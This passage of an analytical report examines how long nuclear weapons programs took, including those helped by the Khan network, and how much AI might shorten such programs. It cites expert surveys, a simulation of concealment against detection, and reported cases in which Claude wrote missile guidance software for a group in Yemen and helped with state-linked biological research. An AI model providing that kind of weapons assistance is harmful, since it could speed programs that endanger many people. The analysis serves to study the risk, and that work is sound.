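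The records for both countries rely heavily on what their governments told inspectors, and both governments had reasons to make their early efforts seem weak. The IAEA calls a statement "consistent" when it fits all the other evidence, and "not inconsistent" when there is too little evidence to confirm it but nothing credible against it. Iran's account of its three researchers and Libya's account of its fruitless decade with the expert are both "not inconsistent".

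### North Korea: a thin record

North Korea's enrichment program has no comparable inspection record, and the date when the network's help began is uncertain. Montgomery writes that North Korea chose a better Pakistani design than Iran and Libya had started with and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. North Korea disclosed an enrichment plant in 2010. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not bring that test forward by much, though the help may have allowed North Korea to build a larger arsenal afterwards. This evidence doesn't show how long North Korea took to get its centrifuges working, which is unfortunate because it may have been the network's most capable customer.

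| State | First help from Khan or his network | First working enrichment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1974 or 1975 | April 1978, by Khan's account | Weapon claimed in December 1984; tests in May 1998 |
| Iran | 1987 | Single machines at the end of the 1990s; a plant by 2007 | Nearly 3,000 machines installed in November 2007 |
| Libya | Agreement between 1989 and 1991, after an offer in 1984 | None; one machine tested in October 2000 without uranium | Renounced in December 2003 |
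| North Korea | Uncertain | Uncertain; plant disclosed in 2010 | First test in 2006 used plutonium |

### Why the results differed

Khan blamed his customers, saying the Iranians and Libyans had lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how to use what he sold them. He had an interest in making his sales look harmless, but the Libyan official who turned him down in 1984 had reached the same view about his own country. A weak engineering base explains why Libya took three years to run one of 20 ready-made machines, and why Iran left its newer drawings unused.

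This explanation fits Pakistan less well. Montgomery thinks Pakistan's industry was also poorly suited to the work, yet the project enriched uranium within two years of Khan taking charge. Political commitment is the more obvious difference. Pakistan had lost a war to India in 1971 and then seen India test a nuclear device, and it responded with long hours and a new laboratory. Three researchers in six years was a much smaller effort. Libya may never have been fully committed either, since some historians think its program was partly a bargaining chip. But it ordered 10,000 centrifuges, so it was presumably serious to some degree, and it seems to have been more willing to spend money than to train people.

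Bad management can't be the main reason Libya failed, because Pakistan's program was badly managed too. Pakistan's two nuclear organisations fought each other for years, and hardly anyone supervised Khan. Joshua Pollack, an editor at *The Nonproliferation Review*, concludes in a comment on Ahmed's book that the program succeeded despite these rivalries. Libya repeatedly reorganised the bodies in charge of its nuclear work between 1986 and 2003, which may have done more harm there because it had fewer specialists to lose.

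Incomplete deliveries mattered most in the last year or so of the Libyan program, when even highly skilled staff could not have assembled the newer machines without the missing parts. But Libya had owned complete machines of the older type since 1997.

Exposure also came too late to explain why Iran and Libya progressed slowly before 2000. Iran acknowledged its centrifuge program in February 2003, and American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. Exposure doesn't always stop a program. In 1978 the United States discovered what Pakistan was doing, and in April 1979 it cut off aid, but Pakistan carried on. After a shipment to Libya was seized in 2003, Libya, which had little to lose by then, gave up its program within months.

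Commitment and engineering skill therefore explain most of the difference. They are hard to separate because a committed government can train engineers, as Iran slowly did.

### Did the network save its customers time?

After the network came to light, many analysts feared that any government with enough money could now buy what it needed to build a bomb. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) described trade among developing countries as a new challenge to the system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The IISS study raised the possibility that states and even terrorists could buy nuclear technology "off-the-shelf", in the words of a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative.

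Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, replied that Iran, Libya and North Korea had been unable to shorten their development times significantly because they lacked tacit knowledge. His later essay makes the stronger claim that the spread of centrifuges was on balance a success for nonproliferation. It argues that customers chose centrifuges as a shortcut, though the technology suited them badly and they might have built something simpler. They also all bought related equipment, which gave foreign intelligence services a pattern to look for, and knowledge of the machines later helped outsiders sabotage Iran's plant.

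The 2005 version holds up better than the later one. Twenty years from first purchase to a working plant is slow, and Libya's program failed. But to say that the network slowed these states, we need to know how they would have done without it. The Libyan evidence suggests that the network helped, though Libya got little for its money. Libya worked with a foreign expert for a decade without producing a working centrifuge, but had one five years after it returned to the network.

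People who believe the network removed years of work can make a similar argument about Iran. Three researchers were unlikely to have invented a centrifuge between 1987 and 1993, and a larger team starting from nothing in the 1990s would have had to invent one first. The network probably saved Iran some years compared with an equally small program without help. Montgomery argues that a bigger program with a simpler design might have been faster still, but Iran showed no sign at the time of wanting to pay for one. Statistical studies of nuclear assistance face the same difficulty, since the states that seek help are often those least able to use it.

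The delays can be sorted as follows:

| State | Delay | Length | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Developing a centrifuge from flawed plans | Up to six years, by Kemp's estimate | Knowledge-limited, partly in the choice of design |
| Pakistan | From first enrichment to weapon grade | Nearly five years | Material-limited and knowledge-limited (tacit) |
| Iran | Three researchers working alone | 1987 to 1993 | Organisational and knowledge-limited |
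| Iran | Learning to make reliable machines | 1993 to 1999 | Knowledge-limited (tacit) and material-limited |
| Iran | Newer drawings left unused | 1996 to 2002 | Knowledge-limited (tacit) |
| Libya | Working with the foreign expert | Early 1980s to 1992 | Knowledge-limited (tacit) and organisational |
| Libya | Getting one ready-made machine to run | 1997 to 2000 | Knowledge-limited (tacit) |
| Libya | Waiting for the rest of the newer machines | 2002 to 2003 | Material-limited |

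### Who could have used an AI adviser?

Montgomery expects AI to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, and he bases this largely on the Khan network. He argues that a state has to absorb a technology as well as obtain it, which takes money, mature organisations, and the ability to focus and experiment. The analogy to AI is weaker for the reasons behind a design, which Khan's customers didn't get with the plans and which Montgomery counts as tacit knowledge. Engineers can often write such reasons down, and a capable AI model might be able to supply some of them or notice that a drawing was wrong. The intelligence benefit might not carry over either, because advice doesn't have to pass through a factory or a port.

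Libya would probably have gained the least from an AI model, even though it had the most to learn. It had an expert on hand for about a decade who could presumably watch the technicians work and correct them, but it still had no working machine at the end. A model that could only give written advice would have had to achieve more with the same technicians. Its most valuable advice might have been to train people before buying equipment, or to abandon the effort.

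In 1976 Pakistan had staff, money and a government in a hurry, so it could have acted on good advice immediately. If Kemp's comparison is roughly right, choosing the right design might have saved it a few years. But Pakistan also had Khan, trained scientists and eventually Chinese help, so it could have got many of the model's answers from other sources.

Iran changed the most over the period. In 1987 it had three researchers, who had nobody to ask and could have done little with answers. By 1998 it had more staff, university research under way, a store of equipment, and specific technical questions it was already sending to the network. The same AI model would probably have saved Iran far more time in 1998 than in 1987, even though the Iranians knew more and needed fewer answers.

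## What comparisons across many countries show

Khan helped only four states, and each had its own reasons for being quick or slow. Political scientists have therefore listed every government known to have wanted nuclear weapons, dated each program, and looked for patterns across the whole group. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) counts only 31 countries that at least explored the idea, 17 that launched a program, and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. Another copy of Bleek's summary gives 16 programs, so even these totals are not settled.

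### Dating a program

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divide the path to a weapon into three stages: exploring the option, pursuing it, and acquiring a weapon. Studies of how long programs take normally start with the second stage.

In *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, Jo and Gartzke (2006) date a program from the year when the country's highest decision-maker authorised it. For states that never declared a program, they use the year when nuclear activity seemed to increase noticeably. They therefore date North Korea's program from 1982, when South Korean intelligence first reported construction at Yongbyon. The government may have decided earlier, so this rule can make secret programs look shorter than they were.

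Britain's program took either 11 years or six to reach its 1952 test, depending on the starting date. Jo and Gartzke start in 1941, when Churchill and his military chiefs gave the bomb priority, while Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, starts in 1946. The shorter period leaves out the years when British scientists were helping to build the American bomb, even though Britain's program used what they learned there. For a country starting from nothing, 11 years is probably the better guide, although the war also slowed Britain down.

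Other countries have similar problems:

| Country | Hymans | Jo and Gartzke |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1946 to 1952 (6 years) | 1941 to 1952 (11 years) |
| South Africa | 1974 to 1979 (5 years) | 1971 to 1979 (8 years) |
| Pakistan | 1972 to 1990 (18 years) | 1972 to 1987 (15 years) |
| Iraq | 1982 to 1991, no weapon (9 years) | 1973 to 2002, no weapon (29 years) |
| Argentina | No weapons program | 1976 to 1990, no weapon (14 years) |

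Jo and Gartzke start Iraq's program when Iraq began negotiating for French reactors and end it 11 years after the Iraq Survey Group says Saddam gave it up. Pakistan's end date is disputed. Jo and Gartzke use 1987, when A.Q. Khan strongly hinted that the country had a weapon, but he later claimed it had one in 1984.

### Hymans's slowdown

If a lack of scientific knowledge had been the main obstacle, programs should have become faster as more of the science became public, and many experts expected them to. Hymans quotes Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American weapons program, who wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialised society with enough determination could build a bomb in under three years.

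Hymans finds that programs became slower. He lists 17 states that decided to build a nuclear weapon or, in India's case, a "peaceful" nuclear explosive. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded when he wrote: South Africa in five years, Pakistan in 18 and North Korea in 29, an average of about 17 years. Six had given up, and Iran's program was unresolved.

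The slowdown among successful programs does not depend on Hymans's choice of dates. With Jo and Gartzke's starting dates, the same early programs took about eight years on average and the later ones still took about 17.

The evidence that the success rate fell is weaker. Jo and Gartzke also count programs in wartime Germany, wartime Japan, Sweden and Taiwan, as well as an early one in Yugoslavia, all of which started before 1970 and failed. Hymans leaves most of them out because he thinks they only "dipped their toes in the water". On Jo and Gartzke's list, seven of the 12 early programs succeeded, compared with three of the nine later ones. A difference of that size among 21 programs could easily be due to chance.

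#### Interference by politicians

Hymans argues that later programs were slower because their leaders managed them badly. Difficult technical work requires many enthusiastic and meticulous scientists and engineers, and they are more likely to work this way for a leader who respects their professional judgement. In states with weak institutions, nothing stops the leader from overruling or intimidating them. Hymans thinks more of the later programs were in such states.

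Hymans's main example of good management is China. In a review of the book, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) describes how Mao made the bomb a priority and left Nie Rongzhen, a gifted organiser, free to run the work. In Yugoslavia, by contrast, Tito ordered his generals to build a bomb after India's 1974 test, but they never did. The review says China succeeded after "about half a decade", but Hymans's chart shows nine years from 1955, so the review presumably counts from a later date.

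Hymans argues that less familiarity with nuclear technology doesn't explain the slowdown, since most of the later states had run a research reactor for years before they started. He also rejects wavering leadership as an explanation, because France's program took less than six years even though several prime ministers tried to stop it.

The Soviet Union is a difficult case for this theory because its scientists worked in fear of punishment but finished in four years by Hymans's count. Pakistan's program also succeeded despite bad management. Hindsight may also bias judgments of management, because a historian who knows that a project succeeded will find it easier to call its manager gifted.

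#### Controls, caution and weak industry

After India's 1974 test, the governments that already had nuclear weapons made it much harder for others to get them. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear policy at Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that exporting countries agreed which items required international inspection, and that membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty grew to 91 countries by 1975. Such measures, he writes, increased the cost, time and risk of building a bomb. *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, also lists sabotaged components, murdered scientists, sanctions and a shrinking black market among the obstacles Iran faced. If such obstacles explain most of the slowdown in later programs, those programs weren't necessarily worse managed than early ones.

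Some states were also slow on purpose. Robichaud points out that the treaty allows a government to build up enrichment and other capabilities for civilian use, and thinks Iran might already have succeeded if it had been more patient about the weapon. India's ten years in Hymans's list include about six when the project was officially cancelled, though some scientists continued without permission. But India started before 1970, so excluding those years would make the early programs look even faster and the slowdown greater.

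Weak industry probably matters too. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) finds that a state which produces steel and has more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity is over 29 times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year as a similar state below that level. The first nuclear states were mostly industrial powers, while Libya, Pakistan and North Korea were not. Hymans replies that China and Pakistan succeeded despite being poor, and that economic resources alone can't explain the trend.

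All these explanations predict that programs after about 1970 would be slower. There were only ten later programs, three of them successful, which is too few to tell how much each cause contributed. But the data make it unlikely that the later programs were held back mainly by a lack of public scientific knowledge.

### Does foreign help speed a program up?

Kroenig mainly studies the effect of foreign help. His dataset covers 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. For each year, it records whether a state had ever received "sensitive" assistance, which means help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of fissile material, or help with a plant to produce it. Ordinary reactors and missiles don't count. Twelve states received sensitive assistance, and Kroenig required at least two sources for each case.

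The study uses a hazard model, which estimates how a given factor changes the chance that a state without a weapon will acquire one in any given year. Sensitive help raises that chance by 711 percent, to about eight times its level without help. Among the 18 countries with weapons programs, the increase is 338 percent. A separate comparison of helped states with similar unhelped ones gives an increase of more than 1,200 percent.

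To see what 338 percent would mean, suppose a program without help has a three percent chance of succeeding each year. Its chance of succeeding within ten years would be about one in four without help and about three in four with it.

The estimate depends on very few successes. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons during the period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. Kroenig reports that removing any one of the three doesn't change the result, but removing any two makes it statistically insignificant.

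Kroenig's figure also measures the effect of much more than advice. France built Israel a reactor and a plutonium plant, trained its scientists, and supplied a weapon design. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until an enrichment plant was fully working. Because the recipients got equipment and experienced colleagues along with explicit knowledge, the figure can't be used to estimate the effect of written advice alone.

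The results for civilian help are less consistent. Kroenig found that help with ordinary reactors seemed, if anything, to make states less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), which uses more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements, finds that states receiving civilian help are more likely both to start a weapons program and to succeed. The two studies define help differently, which may explain the disagreement.

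#### Montgomery's objection

Alexander Montgomery, who thinks Khan's plans slowed Pakistan down, makes the argument more generally in a 2013 book chapter subtitled "When Nuclear Assistance Impedes Nuclear Programs". According to *Alexander H. Montgomery*, the Wilson Center's profile of his research, every other country has taken longer than the Manhattan Project did, and he attributes this to the difficulty of moving nuclear ideas and equipment from one setting to another.

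In a rough comparison of durations, sensitive help does not seem to have sped up weapons programs. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, the three successful states on Kroenig's list of recipients took about 11 years on average. The six that succeeded without sensitive help took about seven, if India's program ends with its 1974 test. But the unhelped group includes the United States, which had an enormous wartime budget. It also includes the Soviet Union and Britain, because Kroenig counts neither Soviet spying nor British work at Los Alamos as sensitive help.

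Kroenig and Montgomery could both be right. Suppose a weak program would have failed alone but succeeds after 20 years with foreign help. That program raises both the success rate and the average duration for helped states, so help seems to make programs more likely to succeed but slower.

Neither the success rates nor the durations show what a state that received help would have done without it. In other research, Kroenig finds that suppliers tend to help states with which they share an enemy. Such states may want a bomb more than others, and may have worked harder for it even without help. His model accounts for long-running rivalries, but it has no measure of a government's commitment or the quality of its managers.

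### Kemp on centrifuges

R. Scott Kemp's research is the most serious challenge to the view that a shortage of skill holds programs back. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) examines how twenty countries developed centrifuges. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he concludes that 14 of them succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", and that many or most developing countries could now match those resources.

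Kemp thinks a lack of access to technology hindered countries seeking nuclear weapons until the 1970s and 1980s. MIT News' *3 Questions* reports his finding that today's nonproliferation policies would not have prevented past centrifuge programs. He therefore wants governments to rely less on controlling technology and focus more on why states want nuclear weapons.

If Kemp is right, ordinary engineers could acquire tacit knowledge fairly quickly with a suitable design, and Iran and Libya struggled partly because they had bought machines that were too demanding for them. But this doesn't explain why Libya had apparently failed earlier, when it had a foreign expert's help and had not yet bought any machines. Libya may not have had even Kemp's "minimum" of skilled people.

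Developing a centrifuge is also only one stage of a program. A country could develop one in two years, Kemp's average for simple machines, and still take more than a decade to build a bomb, because it must then build an enrichment plant and learn to run it, as Pakistan had to.

Hymans agrees with Kemp that the technology has become easier, but they differ on why so few states have nuclear weapons. Kemp emphasises the choice not to build them, whereas Hymans thinks many governments that do choose to build them will mismanage the attempt. Hymans also warns that exaggerating what other states can do does harm, and gives the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example.

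### Unfinished and hidden programs

Hymans's average of 17 years covers only the later programs that succeeded. It leaves out Libya, which went 33 years without producing a weapon, and Iran, which had gone about 26. Statisticians call such cases *censored* because we know how long the program ran but not how long it would have taken to succeed.

The Kaplan–Meier method can include programs that stopped without succeeding. It counts each one as unfinished until the year it stopped, then removes it from the calculation. Applied to the durations in Hymans's chart, the method suggests that half of the later programs would have succeeded within 29 years, compared with six years for the early ones. The 29-year figure is the duration of North Korea's program, so the estimate depends heavily on one country.

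The method also assumes that the programs that stopped had the same prospects as those that continued. This is doubtful because a government may give up when its scientists are making little progress. Other programs stopped for reasons unrelated to technical progress, so their lengths reflect diplomacy and war more than the time needed to build a bomb. South Korea received American guarantees of protection, Brazil reached an agreement with Argentina, and Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor.

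Some programs may be missing from these lists. Syria's became known only in 2007, three years after Singh and Way published theirs. If other governments tried and failed in secret in the 1950s or 1960s, the early record looks better than it was, and the decline Hymans found is smaller than it appears.

Adding more years of data doesn't solve the shortage of cases. Kroenig's dataset has 5,901 observations, one for each country in each year, but only nine acquisitions. The political scientist Kaplow raises another problem. Most statistical models assume that the causes of proliferation have stayed the same since 1945, although technology, alliances and international controls have all changed. A researcher who looks only at recent decades to avoid this problem has even fewer cases.

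These datasets cover only nuclear weapons, and biological programs would be harder to date. A nuclear test provides a fairly clear finishing date, and outsiders can sometimes see a reactor or enrichment plant being built. Biological programs can use buildings that look civilian, and scholars may disagree about when a program succeeded, as they do about the Soviet one.

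## What has been observed and judged about AI's help to weapons programs

None of the programs in the historical datasets had access to an AI model, so those records can't show how much one would have helped. The direct evidence is recent and sparse, consisting of experts' opinions, a simulation, one company's account of its users, and a few laboratory and computer tests. None of it measures how much sooner a state got a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon because of AI.

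### Expert judgment: efficiency more than access

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) reports a year-long study of what specialists expect AI to do for weapons programs. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation published it, with funding from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The researchers interviewed experts, ran a survey of about 150 questions, and held a workshop to discuss the results. Respondents answered only on subjects they knew, so most core nuclear questions got 20 to 42 answers, the biological ones 29 to 53, and the chemical ones 17 to 34. Most respondents came from the United States and its allies, and the researchers deliberately favoured people who advise governments.

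The survey included rating scales, but Bajema and Zarka give the results in words, without scores. In outline, they expect the following over five to ten years:

| Stage | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Useful for simulation and analysis, if good data exist | The most useful stage, but ideas still need laboratory proof | Faster discovery, with many tools already available |
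| Acquisition | Some help with supply chains; none in replacing fissile material | Helps less experienced actors work out what they need | One of the most useful stages |
| Production | Modest gains in manufacturing | Disputed | More efficient processes, but the same dangers in handling |
| Weaponisation | Better simulation; practical experience still essential | Little help, partly because few relevant data exist | Some help with design; skill and experiments still essential |
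| Delivery | Better guidance and planning | Help with planning; results remain unpredictable | Help with planning |

Bajema and Zarka sum up the nuclear column as "efficiency, not accessibility". In their view, AI can speed up many tasks but doesn't much reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear program. Respondents similarly saw AI, for all three kinds of weapon, as an accelerator that helps most when an actor already has money and expertise. Many interviewees said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't use the answers.

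This should make states the main beneficiaries, but the experts also expected states to have trouble using AI well. People who build AI systems seldom work in the same teams as weapons scientists, and bureaucratic inertia could slow or derail attempts to bring them together, which could delay a state's adoption of AI.

The findings conflict on two points. Survey respondents thought AI and automation could give a major boost to biological production, especially for well-resourced actors, but the list of trends from the expert discussions describes the effect on scaling up production as limited. The interviewees also expected capable states to gain the most, while the list of trends puts mid-level actors, such as scientists who know nothing about weapons, alongside state programs. Without the scores, readers can't tell how many experts held each view. Bajema and Zarka also don't estimate how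 many months AI would save at any stage.

Bajema and Zarka's forecast extends to 2030 or 2035 but assumes AI close to that of 2025. They describe specialised tools that need carefully prepared data, and chatbots that often make things up. They treat agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, as a future development. They accept that their conclusions would change if AI gained capable robots or matched human experts in every field. Their point about fissile material has held up better than their doubts about reliability, because even a more capable model can't produce the material.

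### A simulation of secrecy and detection

A faster program is only useful to a government if nobody stops it. The political scientists Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model whether AI would help a state keep a nuclear program hidden. Their index subtracts the ability of outsiders to detect a program, *D*, from the ability of a state to conceal one, *P*:

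RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Allison and Herzog set *P* at 20 and *D* at 50 for 2025, so their Relative Advantage Index (RAI) starts at −30, in the detectors' favour. These numbers are judgments about who is ahead, and Allison and Herzog describe the index as a way to structure thinking rather than a forecast.

In the simulation, *P* grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, which represents physical limits such as the supply of material. *D* rises in jumps because governments have tended to improve detection after a shock, such as the discovery of Iraq's program in 1991. The simulation represents AI's effect by changing the growth rate of *P*. At first, *P* doubles about every 36 months with "limited" AI, 25 months with "disruptive" AI and seven months with "transformative" AI. Allison and Herzog based these rates on the spread of technologies like 3D printing, the pace of computer chips and recent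 AI progress. They did not measure AI's effect on any weapons program.

They also assume that states make one secret attempt every 20 years on average, and that any attempt has at least a 10 percent chance of discovery. In some runs, the rate of attempts can rise to four times that level once secrecy becomes much easier. The results are the chances of at least one undetected attempt within ten years:

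| AI progress | Ordinary detection upgrades | Large, early upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Large upgrades, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection helps a great deal if AI progress is slow and hardly at all if it is very fast. However, the highest risk figure, 76 percent, depends mainly on a political assumption about how many states try. One attempt every 20 years is half an attempt per decade on average, and at least a tenth of attempts are detected, so the average number of undetected attempts per decade can't exceed 0.45. Transformative AI already brings that average to 0.40, so the risk rises from 33 to 76 percent only because the simulation also assumes that more states try.

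The simulation has no variable for how long a program takes. It counts undetected attempts, so a five-year program and a 15-year program look the same, and a growth rate for *P* can't be converted into years saved.

Leaving out duration may also understate the danger that a program will go undetected. If outsiders have a 10 percent chance of discovering a program each year, a ten-year program has a 35 percent chance of staying hidden throughout, while a five-year program has a 59 percent chance. Acceleration would therefore help a state keep its program secret even if AI did not improve concealment.

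Allison and Herzog disagree with Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to absorb AI as they struggled with centrifuges. They argue that AI is a general commercial product, so most states will already have people who can use it, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone force. This is a good reason to doubt that a weapons program would lack competent AI users, but it is a weaker response to the rest of Montgomery's argument, because someone skilled with AI tools still has to learn how an enrichment plant behaves.

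### What Anthropic saw its users do

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports some direct observations of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including missile work by a group in northern Yemen. The group had three programs: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles in several versions. Anthropic classes these as conventional weapons, so the case is mostly relevant to the delivery stage of a nuclear, biological or chemical program.

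The group used Claude in place of human software engineers. One copy of the model wrote guidance and control software, another did research, and a third reviewed the code. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

AI is unusually well suited to helping with weapons software. A model that writes guidance software produces part of the weapon, whereas someone still has to turn its advice about a plant into working equipment. The model can also test the code in a simulation and correct it before anyone builds anything. Anthropic writes that the users in its weapons-development cases already had the hardware and some expertise with it, so Claude was filling a remaining gap.

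How much time this saved depends on how long the group would have taken to find engineers, and on whether the software or the rocket was holding up the work. Anthropic gives no estimate and says it could see only part of the program. The group returned to Claude soon after the test, which suggests that a model can shorten the wait for a diagnosis, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the diagnosis was right or when the group was ready to fire again.

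In another case, a user in China who was working on a defence against torpedoes had Claude write a proposal of more than 200 pages and criticise successive drafts as a hostile reviewer would. Anthropic does say that this saved time, by shortening the preparation of compliance documents and the usual cycle of human review, but it gives no figures. Time spent waiting for official approval usually counts as organisational delay. A model can evidently speed up the applicant's part of that process, but officials still have to make the decision.

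#### Biological research with links to states

Anthropic also describes five cases of biological research that could contribute to weapons, most of them linked to state institutions or programs, but does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models over several weeks while planning experiments on a dangerous virus. Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited and mostly clerical, with help in analysing data and designing studies. In another, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for a user in about an hour.

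Finishing a grant application in an hour is very fast, but it hardly shortens the research that the grant would pay for. The model could save more time if it also improved the choice of experiments, but Anthropic could not observe whether it did.

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is weak evidence about how many weapons programs use AI. Most Biopreparat scientists did not know what their work was for. Had they used a model, their questions would have looked harmless, and Anthropic might not have recognised the program behind them. Anthropic also chose its published cases because they were notable, so they don't show what such users typically do.

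#### Tests on simulated weapons

Company tests show more clearly how fast the models are improving at this work. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes simulated exercises in which models wrote control software for a small drone and revised it after each flight. In the exercise on reaching a target, Opus 5 succeeded on 20 percent of 540 launches, while the weaker Sonnet 5 succeeded on 0.7 percent. No model could reliably handle the hardest settings.

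Opus 5 led partly because it built its own small simulation and tested its software there before using one of its limited flights. A real program could save time by using a model in the same way to replace some of its physical trials, but a simulated drone leaves out most of what goes wrong with a real one. Anthropic did not measure uplift directly, and it expects shortages of materials to keep holding back many of the groups and states that might use such help.

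### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the best-controlled experiment. It randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of virology tasks in a real laboratory, either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. About 5.2 percent of those with AI completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. Only about nine people finished in total, so the difference is about one person.

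Results on the individual tasks gave slightly more evidence that AI helped. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, and a pooled analysis estimated that its members were about 1.4 times as likely as the other group to succeed on a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have raised the chance of success substantially or lowered it slightly.

The trial doesn't measure how much AI would help a state, because a state would give such work to people who already have the basic skills the novices lacked. Those people might gain more from AI than novices do, as Bajema and Zarka's interviewees expected, or less, because they need it less often.

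The trial also measured whether individuals succeeded over one summer, but a state cares how many months AI saves a team over several years. Even a large benefit to the novices would not have shown that AI could help a program move from the laboratory to production.

### Can a model pass on tacit knowledge?

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge. They think people can put much of this knowledge into words, and that AI models can already convey it. They point to people without formal training who did difficult technical work, including a Norwegian terrorist who made explosives in 2011. They also report that three models from 2024 could accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure.

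Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose research on the Soviet program includes the Stepnogorsk transfer, replies that a person may have correct instructions for a procedure and still lack the skill to carry it out. She adds that a weapons program has to make many procedures work together, which takes an experienced organisation.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as tacit knowledge. If an expert can explain a trick when asked the right question, the trick was only unwritten, and a model may be able to supply it. Brent and McKelvey are probably right that earlier writers counted many such tricks as tacit. But judging by touch or eye whether a culture is healthy is different, because a beginner can be told what to look for and still not be good at recognizing it.

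Neither side's evidence fully supports its conclusion. Brent and McKelvey show that a model can produce correct instructions, but not that a reader could follow them. Their explosives example is also a poor match for work with living organisms. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's strongest cases, such as Stepnogorsk, involve written protocols rather than an adviser who can answer questions.

The trial by Hong and colleagues slightly supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, because access to models did not make novices competent at the whole series of tasks within a summer. Those models are now more than a year old. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that tests had clearly shown its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it could no longer give that assurance for its current models. Anthropic's uncertainty about the newer models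 doesn't show that they can pass on practical skill.

The bacteriophage exercise with Mythos 5.2 doesn't settle the matter either, because graders found the teams' plans far from feasible. The exercise therefore can't show whether people could have carried out good ones. By October 2026, nobody seemed to have used that year's models in a published laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues.

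A better test would use a harmless industrial process, such as making a vaccine ingredient, and trained teams that had never run it. One group of teams would get the full written protocols, a second would get the same protocols plus a current AI model, and a third would get the protocols plus a visit from people who had run the process. The researchers would record how many weeks each team took to produce several good batches in a row.

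If the teams with the model finished about as soon as those with experienced visitors, Brent and McKelvey's view would look much stronger. If the teams with the model did no better than those with only documents, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would be right about skill. The model might also speed up each step but barely change the date of the first good batch, because the teams still had to fit the steps together. That would support her claim about integration, even if Brent and McKelvey were right that a model can teach the individual procedures.

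## Which historical delays AI would shorten, and by how much

Until someone runs a trial like that, an estimate of how much AI would speed up a weapons program has to combine two kinds of evidence. Companies can test how much faster a model makes particular tasks, and the histories show roughly what share of a program's time went into such tasks. This is *k*, the knowledge-limited share in the formula for work done in sequence.

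The table gives a low and a high value of *k* for each program, both judgments based on the delays in the histories. No historian has published such figures, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones. The low value counts the time that good written advice would probably have saved. The high value also includes the time an experienced colleague might have saved, with doubtful delays counted as knowledge-limited.

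| Program | Duration | Main delays | *k*, low to high | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 2 years 7 months from the approval of full-scale plants | Material-limited: plants and their output. Knowledge-limited: design change, plant faults | 0.1 to 0.3 | Low: about three months lost to the design change and the Hanford shutdown. High: adds faults and enlargements at the plants |
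| Soviet bomb | 4 years from Stalin's order | Material-limited: uranium, reactor | 0.05 to 0.2 | Spies had already supplied the design. High: adds trouble with the reactor |
| British bomb | 6 years 10 months from the reactor's approval | Material-limited: plant | 0.05 to 0.2 | Low: a few months of problems with the weapon. High: adds about a year at the plant |
| South Africa, nuclear | About 8½ years from the start of construction | Material-limited: plant, accumulating uranium | 0.1 to 0.3 | Low: trouble starting up an untried process. High: adds a better choice of process |
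| Pakistan | About 10½ years to the claimed weapon | Knowledge-limited: choice of centrifuge. Mixed: main plant | 0.1 to 0.45 | Low: much of the work overlapped. High: accepts Kemp's comparison, which implies four lost years, and adds some faults |
| Iraq, nuclear | Almost 11 years, had it finished in late 1992 | Organisational: five years without commitment. Mixed: plants | 0.1 to 0.25 | Almost nothing before 1987; between a fifth and a half of the time after that |
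| Iran | 20 years to a working plant, not a weapon | Organisational: tiny staff, suspension. Mixed: learning to make machines | 0.1 to 0.4 | Low: few staff could use advice before 1993. High: counts most of 1993 to 2002 |
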